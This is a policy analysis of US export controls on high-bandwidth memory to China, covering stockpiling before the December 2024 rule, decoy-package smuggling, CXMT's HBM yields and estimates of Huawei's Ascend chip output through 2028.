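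BIS left out CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker and one of only two Chinese companies that CSIS considered to have a credible path to advanced HBM. CXMT expanded from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, buying large numbers of foreign machines to do so. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report by DigiTimes Asia that the Japanese government argued forcefully against listing CXMT. AI Frontiers also attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45% of its revenue in China.

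As of February 2026, CXMT was still not on the Entity List. AI Frontiers reports that it was instead on a more limited list that affects only its dealings with the US Department of War. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering adding it to the Entity List, but AI Frontiers believes the agency shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons. CXMT is still subject to the nationwide controls on HBM and advanced tools, and to the restrictions on factories that make advanced DRAM. But without an Entity List entry, it can much more easily buy versatile machines for its ordinary memory business. CSIS warns that the company could later apply the experience and scale it gains there to HBM.

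BIS did list XMC, a YMTC subsidiary that CSIS describes as Huawei's main partner for making HBM, but gave it access to a new exception for factories that don't currently make advanced chips. Suppliers can sell such a factory less sensitive equipment if they notify BIS 45 days in advance, report each installation and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. CSIS considers XMC's access to the exception a greater risk than the omission of CXMT from the list.

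In November 2025, as part of trade talks with China, BIS suspended its "Affiliates Rule" for a year. The rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

### The arguments over the rule

Supporters of the controls see HBM as an unusually good chokepoint. CSIS wrote that cutting China off from it would be a "devastating blow" to the country's AI ambitions. Very few companies make HBM, all of them depend on American tools, and the United States can withhold the memory without interrupting American AI chip production. Without fast memory, even a good Chinese logic die would often sit idle.

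China also had no quick substitute. When the rule came out, CXMT had only recently begun mass production of HBM2, which Samsung had been making since 2016, and Wang estimated that China was six to eight years behind. AI Frontiers forecast that Chinese production in 2026 would fall far short of demand. It recommends that the United States tighten the controls and announce future ones with as little warning as possible, because Chinese companies used the months before the rule took effect to stockpile millions of stacks.

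Samsung bore most of the immediate commercial cost. Wang calls it a "big loser" because the rule banned sales that had brought in a fifth of its HBM revenue. Its longer-run loss depends on whether it could sell the same memory elsewhere. Demand was strong, as SK Hynix and Micron had already sold their production until late 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected the market to double that year. Samsung was less able to benefit because it had trouble qualifying its memory for Nvidia's newest chips, which was a problem with its products rather than a lasting effect of the rule.

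The controls also put the United States at odds with allies whose companies earn a great deal in China. Japan can decide how strictly to treat exports from its territory, and Japanese law doesn't give its government the same broad power the US government has to restrict sales to a named company. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States persuade Japan to change its law or help Tokyo Electron find other customers. As a last resort, it suggests revoking Japan's exemption, which would bring more Japanese exports under US control but could reduce the cooperation that US controls depend on.

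The most serious objection is that the rule gives Chinese chip designers a reason to buy Chinese memory. Wang points out that CXMT had neglected HBM, probably because it saw little market for it. With foreign supplies restricted, Chinese designers have to buy from domestic suppliers, which can spend the revenue on further research. After BIS announced the rule, several Chinese industry groups warned companies that American chips were unreliable. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had similarly argued that controls on processors risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors".

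The evidence for this effect is suggestive. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, ten months before the rule but shortly after American commentators had proposed controls on HBM. By February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that the technology CXMT was developing was only three to four years behind the leaders. That figure isn't directly comparable with Wang's, which was based on the memory CXMT was already mass-producing. But China's leaders had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, so CXMT might have entered the HBM market anyway as demand for AI chips grew.

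Wang expects the controls to make China's progress slower and more expensive without stopping it. How much slower depends largely on China's access to chipmaking equipment. The ban on foreign memory increases demand for CXMT's products, while the equipment controls limit how much CXMT can make. For machines from Japan and the Netherlands, those limits depend heavily on what the Japanese and Dutch governments decide.

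## How restricted memory has still reached China

The December 2024 controls reduced the flow of foreign HBM to China but did not end it. Chinese companies bought millions of stacks before the controls took effect, and smugglers have since brought in more by attaching it to unwanted processors. Analysts have estimated the size of the advance purchases, which were mostly legal, but nobody has published a reliable figure for the smuggling.

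### The stockpile

Chinese companies started stockpiling HBM long before BIS announced a rule restricting it. According to The Manila Times' *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung HBM chips* (2024), Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more of Samsung's HBM since early 2024 because they expected US restrictions. One of the report's anonymous sources said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

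The most detailed estimate of the total comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. BIS announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks. That leaves 4.4 million that Samsung shipped earlier and 1.6 million from other suppliers or by other routes.

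Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip that it sold in large numbers in 2025, carries eight stacks. The stockpile was therefore enough for:

13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 1.6 million chips

The stacks that arrived in December 2024 alone would equip 875,000 chips. AI Frontiers values the stacks at more than $1 billion, or over $140 each.

Samsung's Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues. The United States had restricted some buyers and uses before the country-wide ban, as CSIS notes, so it is unclear whether every customer could lawfully resell to Huawei.

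These figures are estimates. AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after. The matching totals are weak confirmation because SemiAnalysis published the 13 million figure first. Wang puts China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20%, which also fits poorly with such a rush in December unless the stacks were cheap older models or the figure predates the rush.

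The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of HBM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardowns don't show when or how Huawei got the memory.

### What the notice period cost

By SemiAnalysis's figures, more than half of the stockpile reached China after BIS had published the rule but before companies had to comply with it. If BIS had made the rule binding on the day it was published, it could have kept up to 7 million stacks out of China. The actual number would probably have been smaller, because buyers who feared a sudden ban would have bought more in advance.

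Removing the four-week gap would not have stopped the earlier purchases. AI Frontiers says the US government signalled over nine months that HBM controls were coming, and Patel and colleagues also blame officials and the press for publicising the restrictions in advance. To prevent those purchases, BIS would have had to prepare the rule in secret.

Secrecy makes it harder for the United States to win over its allies, which takes time, but AI Frontiers considers the tradeoff worthwhile. That position is easier to defend for memory than for chipmaking machines, because US law already applied to Samsung and SK Hynix through their American equipment. BIS could therefore bind all three major suppliers without waiting for South Korea to pass its own law.

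Machines are different because BIS left much of the control over them to allied governments. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American restrictions six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories place rush orders with Japanese suppliers, while American competitors cannot sell to them. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. A faster American rule without allied agreement could simply move sales of these machines to Japan.

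In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to exhaust its stockpile of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Any further supply from Samsung or SK Hynix would then have to get past the controls.

### Decoy packages in 2024 and 2025

BIS classifies a package by its processor when processing is the main function, so a seller can attach restricted memory to a very weak processor and export the two together under the processor's export code. The buyer then removes the memory and discards the rest.

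*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of such a trade. CoAsia Electronics, the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, supplied HBM2E stacks to the Taiwanese design firm Faraday Technology. Faraday had a packaging company, SPIL, join them to a cheap logic die made with an older, 16-nanometre process, and then shipped the packages to China. The analysts considered this "technically allowed" and believed that the packages were built to make the memory easy to remove.

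Their main public evidence was CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply in early 2025, just after the controls took effect. The timing is suspicious, but revenue can't show what happened to the packages once they reached China.

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. If that were true, the packages would have been useless as a source of memory.

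By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the trade had stopped, because revenues at the suspected firms had returned to normal. They credited their own disclosures, made privately in January and publicly later. AI Frontiers repeated this judgement in February 2026, but warned that the incentive to smuggle remained strong. Normal revenues could show only that those firms had stopped, and Patel and colleagues said that HBM might still be arriving from other sources.

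### The trade described in November 2026

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026, brought decoy packages back into the news. The reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know the company's supply chain, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026).

One smuggler owns a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres, but the firm gives him a reason to order advanced memory in volume. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the memory to the processors and send the packages to Hong Kong as processors. Couriers and commuters then carry them into mainland China, where workshops remove the memory, ruining many of the stacks.

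Unlike the 2025 trade, this one involves HBM3E, which is two generations newer than HBM2E, and uses packaging firms in several countries. It may also have started before AI Frontiers described the first breach as contained. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If the broker is right, people in China were already trading HBM3E in late 2025, a few months before the AI Frontiers assessment.

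Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would rely largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Those customers would then bear much of the expense and legal risk of obtaining a part that neither company is allowed to sell to China.

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if the report is accurate, because in this scheme the memory makers sell to a design firm that appears to have a legitimate use for the product. They could still face trouble, and Han Seung-gon (한승곤, 2026), in *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, cites the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as an example. After TSMC-made silicon turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, the United States opened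 an investigation and ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips to China.

It is debatable whether the trade breaks US law, a question raised in Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*. TechRadar doubts that processing can be the "dominant function" of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. On that reading, the packages already need a licence and the problem is enforcement. If the exports are technically legal, as the analysts said in 2025, BIS would have to change the rule to stop them.

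### How much the evidence can support

The November report relies heavily on anonymous dealers. TechRadar points out that it contains no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates, and The Information itself said the extent of the smuggling was unclear. The many articles that followed mostly repeat the same account, so they add little confirmation.

The basic claim is still plausible because the method depends on a gap visible in the text of the rule and closely resembles what SemiAnalysis described 18 months earlier. The Information also spoke to people on both the selling and the buying side. Its report is therefore reasonable evidence that decoy packages are reaching China, but it can't show whether they supply hundreds of AI chips or tens of thousands.

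The price of $4,000 per unit doesn't settle this either, but it does suggest that foreign HBM is scarce in China and that some buyers want it badly. Epoch AI likewise identifies HBM as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. A chip usually needs six to eight units, so Han puts the cost of memory for one chip at $24,000 to $32,000, excluding the processor, server and electricity.

But smugglers could charge $4,000 whether they sold small quantities to desperate buyers or large quantities that still fell short of demand. The price implies only that they have not brought in enough to satisfy everyone who would pay less.

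Export controls cannot explain the whole increase either, because memory became more expensive everywhere. AI Frontiers reports that the price of ordinary DRAM rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and SemiAnalysis called the shortage a once-in-four-decades event. The broker compared only prices in China on two dates. Isolating the effect of the controls would require comparing the Shenzhen price with what a legal buyer elsewhere paid for the same memory at the same time.

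Part of the price also covers stacks that break during removal. If half the stacks failed, a smuggler would have to buy two for every one sold. The $4,000 figure comes from one broker, and other buyers may have paid more or less.

Even so, stockpiling was much cheaper than smuggling. At $4,000 each, the 7 million stacks from December 2024 would have cost $28 billion. This comparison is rough because much of the stockpile was probably older memory, but smugglers would struggle to replace it for anything near the original cost.

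### Proposed repairs

AI Frontiers recommends that BIS issue "red flag" guidance, a list of warning signs that should make a company question an order. The guidance would have memory makers, packaging firms and other vendors watch for advanced HBM in packages that allow easy removal. The November account suggests another sign that is easier to spot, a little-known design firm ordering large amounts of the best memory for a processor with no obvious customers. Guidance can't stop a packaging firm that is knowingly involved, but it would make it much harder for companies to claim ignorance.

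BIS could also narrow the rule so that it exempts memory inside a package only if a buyer can't remove and reuse it. That condition would be hard to test. Faraday's president called removal impossible, while The Information's sources describe it as routine but wasteful. A determined buyer can accept many broken stacks because each one that survives is worth thousands of dollars.

An easier test might compare a chip's processing speed with its memory bandwidth. The H100 can perform about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory, whereas a decoy with the same memory and a weak logic die would manage far fewer. BIS could require a licence for chips that fall below a minimum ratio. The minimum would have to be low enough to exempt real inference chips, which often combine fast memory with modest processing power. Smugglers could respond by using somewhat better processors, though this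 would raise their costs.

BIS already requires stack counts under its exception for older HBM. These would not help much here, because the counting ends once the finished chips go to their designer, who is the smuggler in the November account.

Insiders may be the best source of information, since a decoy trade requires a distributor, a design firm and a packaging plant. AI Frontiers supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. The bill would reward people who expose export violations and let them report anonymously. The rewards would come from the penalties that violators pay, so the bill would do little about decoy packages if exporting them turned out to be legal.

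More enforcement would also need more staff. AI Frontiers urges Congress to grant BIS the $303 million the president requested, 60% more than its budget of roughly $190 million. It also recommends that the agency investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean firms knowingly broke the rules. Patel and colleagues call for closer work with South Korea and for American intelligence agencies to track HBM smuggling.

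As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have responded publicly to the November report. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November, but the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes it as a measure against remote access, in which Chinese companies use advanced American chips located in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Lee Seok-woo's (이석우) *對中 강경파로 주도권 넘어간 美의회… AI칩 수출통제 고삐* (2026). A decoy's processor would probably be too weak to count as an advanced chip.

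Remote access was arguably the more urgent problem, since it provided about a quarter of China's computing power in 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Lee cites. Members of Congress were trying to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced AI chips to carry location tracking and a means of disabling them remotely. Even if BIS extended that requirement to decoys, a tracker in the processor would be useless once a workshop had removed the memory and thrown the rest away.

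## What the memory shortage did to Huawei's chip output

The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold back China's AI industry only if more memory would let it make more chips. If logic dies ran out first, neither more HBM smuggling nor a stricter ban would change the number of chips. Huawei is the best test case because it sells more AI chips than any other Chinese designer. Patel and colleagues put shipments of its Ascend chips at 507,000 in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million.

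### How Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output

Epoch AI works from memory to chips. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches that memory to the Ascend chip it fits, and divides by the amount each chip carries. For 2026 this gives four groups of chips. Epoch AI publishes the unit counts and the overall total in H100-equivalents, and the split in the last column follows from its method:

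| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with the stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks. It assumes that each holds 16 gigabytes, that 80% went to Huawei, and that 80% of packaged chips work. It then subtracts what Huawei had used by the end of 2025, on 300,000 older 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128:

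Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 GB × 80% = 166.4 million GB

Already used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 80% ≈ 121.6 million GB

Left for 2026: 44.8 million GB × 80% ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 chips

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile to make the other 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese HBM production starts with the number of silicon wafers that Chinese factories devote to it. CXMT supplies most of these wafers, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM. It also allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip and treats published capacity figures as the rate reached at the end of each year. These two timing assumptions alone reduce the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

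The estimate of smuggled HBM is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Taiwanese firms suspected of selling decoy packages and converted it into a quantity of memory at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the result highly speculative, and the method would miss any HBM smuggled through other firms. But Huawei's estimated total output is not very sensitive to this figure. If Huawei received five times as much smuggled HBM in 2026, it could make another 320,000 950DTs, and its output would rise from 880,000 to about 1.04 million H100-equivalents.

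Huawei's output for the year is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error. Each 950 counts as about half an H100, so each 910C must count as roughly 0.79 to reach that total, although it is the older chip. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because fewer of them come out defective when SMIC makes them.

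### Evidence that memory is the limit

Epoch AI's model assumes that memory limits Huawei's chip output, so it can't be used as evidence that memory is the limit. If SMIC or the packaging plants fell short before memory did, the model's figures for domestic output would be upper bounds.

Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies with no more than 20,000 wafers a month, and expected its capacity for advanced chips to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. They also reported that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. With limited bargaining power, Beijing would probably ask first for what its companies needed most.

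Comparing the price of HBM in China with the price elsewhere is a more direct test. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) cites sources who said that HBM on China's grey market typically costs several times what buyers outside the country pay. A ban that keeps out most legal supply can explain that difference, but a global shortage can't.

Huawei's prices fit this account. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies and differ mainly in their memory. By September 2026, a 950PR card sold for more than 80,000 yuan, while Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT. The difference of roughly 170,000 yuan ($25,000) can't all be attributed to the cost of HBM, since Huawei may take a larger profit on its best chip, but it does show how much customers will pay for faster memory. The 950DT's price also puts one of Epoch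 AI's more favourable comparisons out of date. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 and found that the chip might match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

The price increases over time are harder to interpret. Huawei raised its quoted prices for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, and Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. But the price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, also rose by about 30% during 2026. Strong demand for AI chips in general and the rising price of ordinary memory must explain part of that increase.

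Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no constraint. Counting each 910C as 0.79 of an H100, that would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, four to five times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output and about 17% of Nvidia's output. The gap between the two estimates overstates the effect of the controls, because 5 million 910Cs need 40 million memory stacks. Huawei could not have bought that many even if the trade had been legal, since the three big suppliers could not satisfy their existing customers that year. The controls account for some portion of the shortfall of roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

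### Slower memory as a substitute

Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate are 950PRs, which Epoch believes avoid the HBM shortage by using memory close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops. CXMT already made LPDDR in large volumes. The evidence is indirect. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but only half the bandwidth, at 1.6 terabytes per second, which is low for HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory also sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. Huawei describes the memory as a proprietary form of HBM called HiBL 1.0 and has not said who makes it.

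Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a chip reads the user's prompt. The reason follows from the arithmetic of memory and processing. The 950PR can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its logic die stays fully busy only if a program performs at least:

1,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 1.6 trillion bytes per second = 625 operations per byte

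During prefill, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every token in the prompt. With one-byte weights and two operations per weight for each token, a prompt of about 310 tokens reaches the threshold. Many prompts are far longer, particularly when users attach documents. On these prompts, the 950PR is about as fast as the 950DT, which has two and a half times the bandwidth.

In decode, however, when a chip generates its answer one token at a time, the 950DT is faster. For a single user running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the 950PR needs about 44 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, which limits it to 23 tokens per second, while the 950DT could reach 57. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, using the 950PR to process prompts and the 950DT to generate replies.

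This is a sensible design for any company short of HBM. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has almost the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR, and that American AI companies may be using it in the same way. But a data centre can't run on prefill chips alone. Patel and colleagues considered LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading models at scale and for reinforcement learning. In that stage of training, a model generates many answers, which is decode work, and learns from the ones that score well.

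H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so a 950PR counts the same as a 950DT, and 950PRs make up about 43% of Huawei's total for 2026. Part of that capacity will be of little use unless operators can find enough chips with fast memory to pair with the 950PRs. Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no further chips like the 950PR, though Epoch AI warns that plans can change if HBM stays scarce.

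CXMT may be trying to relieve the memory bottleneck with 3D DRAM instead of HBM. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) relays a Korean report that Chinese companies have built samples of 3D DRAM and have projects under way with customers. Nobody yet knows whether this memory can match HBM in inference, what it would cost, or how many of the chips would work.

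### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

CXMT has moved through the generations of HBM faster than many analysts expected, but it still makes very little HBM. In June 2026, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) described CXMT as struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3 and increasingly likely to skip to HBM3E. At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as trial production and suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

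Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), the most detailed account, reported in late October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output met the specification, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation. Samsung, meanwhile, was selling HBM4 and had sent customers samples of HBM4's successor.

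Those yields are low because the factory has to succeed twice. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with 35% of the memory dies passing inspection and 70% of the stacks surviving assembly:

35% × 70% ≈ 25%

Taller HBM stacks are harder to assemble. If each layer had a 95% chance of surviving the heat, bending and bonding, 66% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 54% of twelve-layer ones. The best foreign HBM has twelve layers or more. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's documents that the 950DT comes in a 96-gigabyte version as well as a 144-gigabyte one because the shorter stacks are easier for CXMT to make.

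CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Ordinary DRAM was so expensive in 2026 that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, largely because they assume that the Chinese government will push for the increase. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

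Equipment constrains CXMT less than the controls might suggest. Besides the tools it had stockpiled, CXMT could still buy machines that make the vertical connections inside a stack from Japanese suppliers, according to Patel and colleagues. The newest bonding machines are restricted, but older ones can do the job more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT can also leave much of the stacking to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, so a control aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the production line. US rules don't restrict hybrid bonders, and there are signs of heavy Chinese buying. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, earned 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI.

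Other Chinese HBM suppliers matter less for now. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. JHICC and Swaysure may become significant by 2030. Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 but has not named its manufacturer.

That silence matters because the 950DT is now in use. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on it began running in mid-November, at a cost of 1 billion yuan. Even if the whole budget went on chips, it would buy only about 4,000 at the price Reuters reported. Yet Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume as of 25 November. Either an undisclosed Chinese factory is supplying Huawei or the first 950DTs contain foreign memory.

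### Comparing the forecasts for 2026

Three forecasts of Chinese HBM production for 2026 appear to differ widely, partly because they count different things:

| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026 | AI chips it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | 7 million "dies" | 600,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1 million stacks in finished Huawei chips | 240,000 950DTs |

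AI Frontiers' figure can't be right as written. It assumes eight stacks per chip and that 70% of packaged chips work. If "dies" means single layers of memory, 7 million would make about 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only 77,000 working chips. If it means finished stacks, the sum comes out correctly:

7 million ÷ 8 × 70% = 612,500 chips

So AI Frontiers was forecasting 7 million stacks, more than three times as many as Patel and colleagues.

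Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues estimate similar numbers of chips from different amounts of memory. A 950DT carries four memory stacks and a 910C carries eight, so Epoch AI's 240,000 chips contain only 960,000 stacks. That total includes only stacks in working Huawei chips, so total production would have to be higher to cover packaging failures and other customers.

By December 2026 even the lower forecasts looked optimistic. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production within the year, which agrees with Downing's later finding. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing to Huawei's output in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's, because little of the estimate depended on Chinese HBM.

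Patel and colleagues went further and predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's total for 2026 is higher, at 1.5 million, but half of those chips are 950PRs, which don't have HBM. The number of Ascends with HBM falls slightly, from about 805,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026, and most of those 750,000 use foreign memory. Patel and colleagues underestimated how readily Huawei would sell chips without HBM.

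### From a memory gap to a performance gap

Huawei's stockpile should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also asks what Huawei could make in later years with Chinese HBM alone. It splits Nvidia's lead into two factors, how much usable HBM each company gets and how much computing power it builds around each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
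| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The bottom row is the product of the two above it. For 2028, 11 × 9 = 99, so Huawei would make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents against nearly 100 million. Its chips would have 3.2% as much total memory bandwidth as Nvidia's. The model is uncertain, but Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the extremes of its range.

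Large-scale smuggling would raise Huawei's chip output but leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it could make eleven times as many chips as with domestic memory alone, or about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. Huawei would need about 110 million 24-gigabyte stacks, more than eight times the entire 2024 stockpile. At the $4,000 per unit that a Shenzhen broker quoted in November 2026, they would cost more than $400 billion.

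Between 2026 and 2028, CXMT's expansion shrinks the memory gap, while Nvidia's newer chips widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte. Huawei has trouble matching those chips because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030.

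Memory still limits Huawei in 2028 in Epoch AI's model, where every extra gigabyte becomes part of an extra chip. But each gigabyte is worth only about a ninth as much to Huawei as to Nvidia, down from a little over a third in 2026. The controls on lithography and chip manufacturing then account for nearly as much of the gap as the memory shortage does.

The ninefold figure also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Early reports said its Rubin Ultra chip would have a terabyte, but because HBM is scarce, Nvidia has considered versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes 256. Less memory per chip means more computing power per gigabyte, whatever the quality of the logic die. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies to use the same total memory, and SMIC might become the bottleneck.

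dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that Huawei has since moved up the launch of the 950DT's successor to early 2027. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation, so the earlier launch would let it get more performance out of each gigabyte of memory that year, but would not increase its memory supply.

### Did the ban speed up Chinese production?

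Critics of the December 2024 rule warned that it would create a market for Chinese HBM. Reporting from 2026 partly supports them. Reuters' sources said CXMT was going ahead with HBM3E despite poor yields because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think those designers would still prefer foreign HBM if they could buy it. So without the ban, CXMT would have had few customers for an inferior and more expensive product, and a strong reason to use its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead.

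The opposing view is that China would have built the industry anyway. Patel and colleagues argue that its pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips predates American export controls. CXMT's history supports this for memory in general. The city of Hefei helped found the company in 2016 and paid for about 80% of the project's first phase. State investors kept funding it through accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan, until it made its first annual profit in 2025. CXMT also began developing HBM3E in 2024, possibly before the ban, though buyers in China were already expecting one by then.

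China's long commitment explains why it has a DRAM maker capable of attempting HBM, but not why that company would give up profitable wafers to make HBM at a 25% yield during the best market for ordinary DRAM in decades. The shortage and the government's response to it are a better explanation for that choice. The ban made the shortage much worse, so it probably brought Chinese HBM forward, perhaps by a few years.

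Whether that makes the ban a mistake depends on the period. If China would have made no HBM without the ban, which the evidence contradicts, the ban would be responsible for about 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei's output in 2028. With legal access to Korean memory, Huawei might have made more than that in 2026 alone, given how many logic dies SMIC could supply. Until about 2028, the ban will probably deny China more computing power than it leads China to build.

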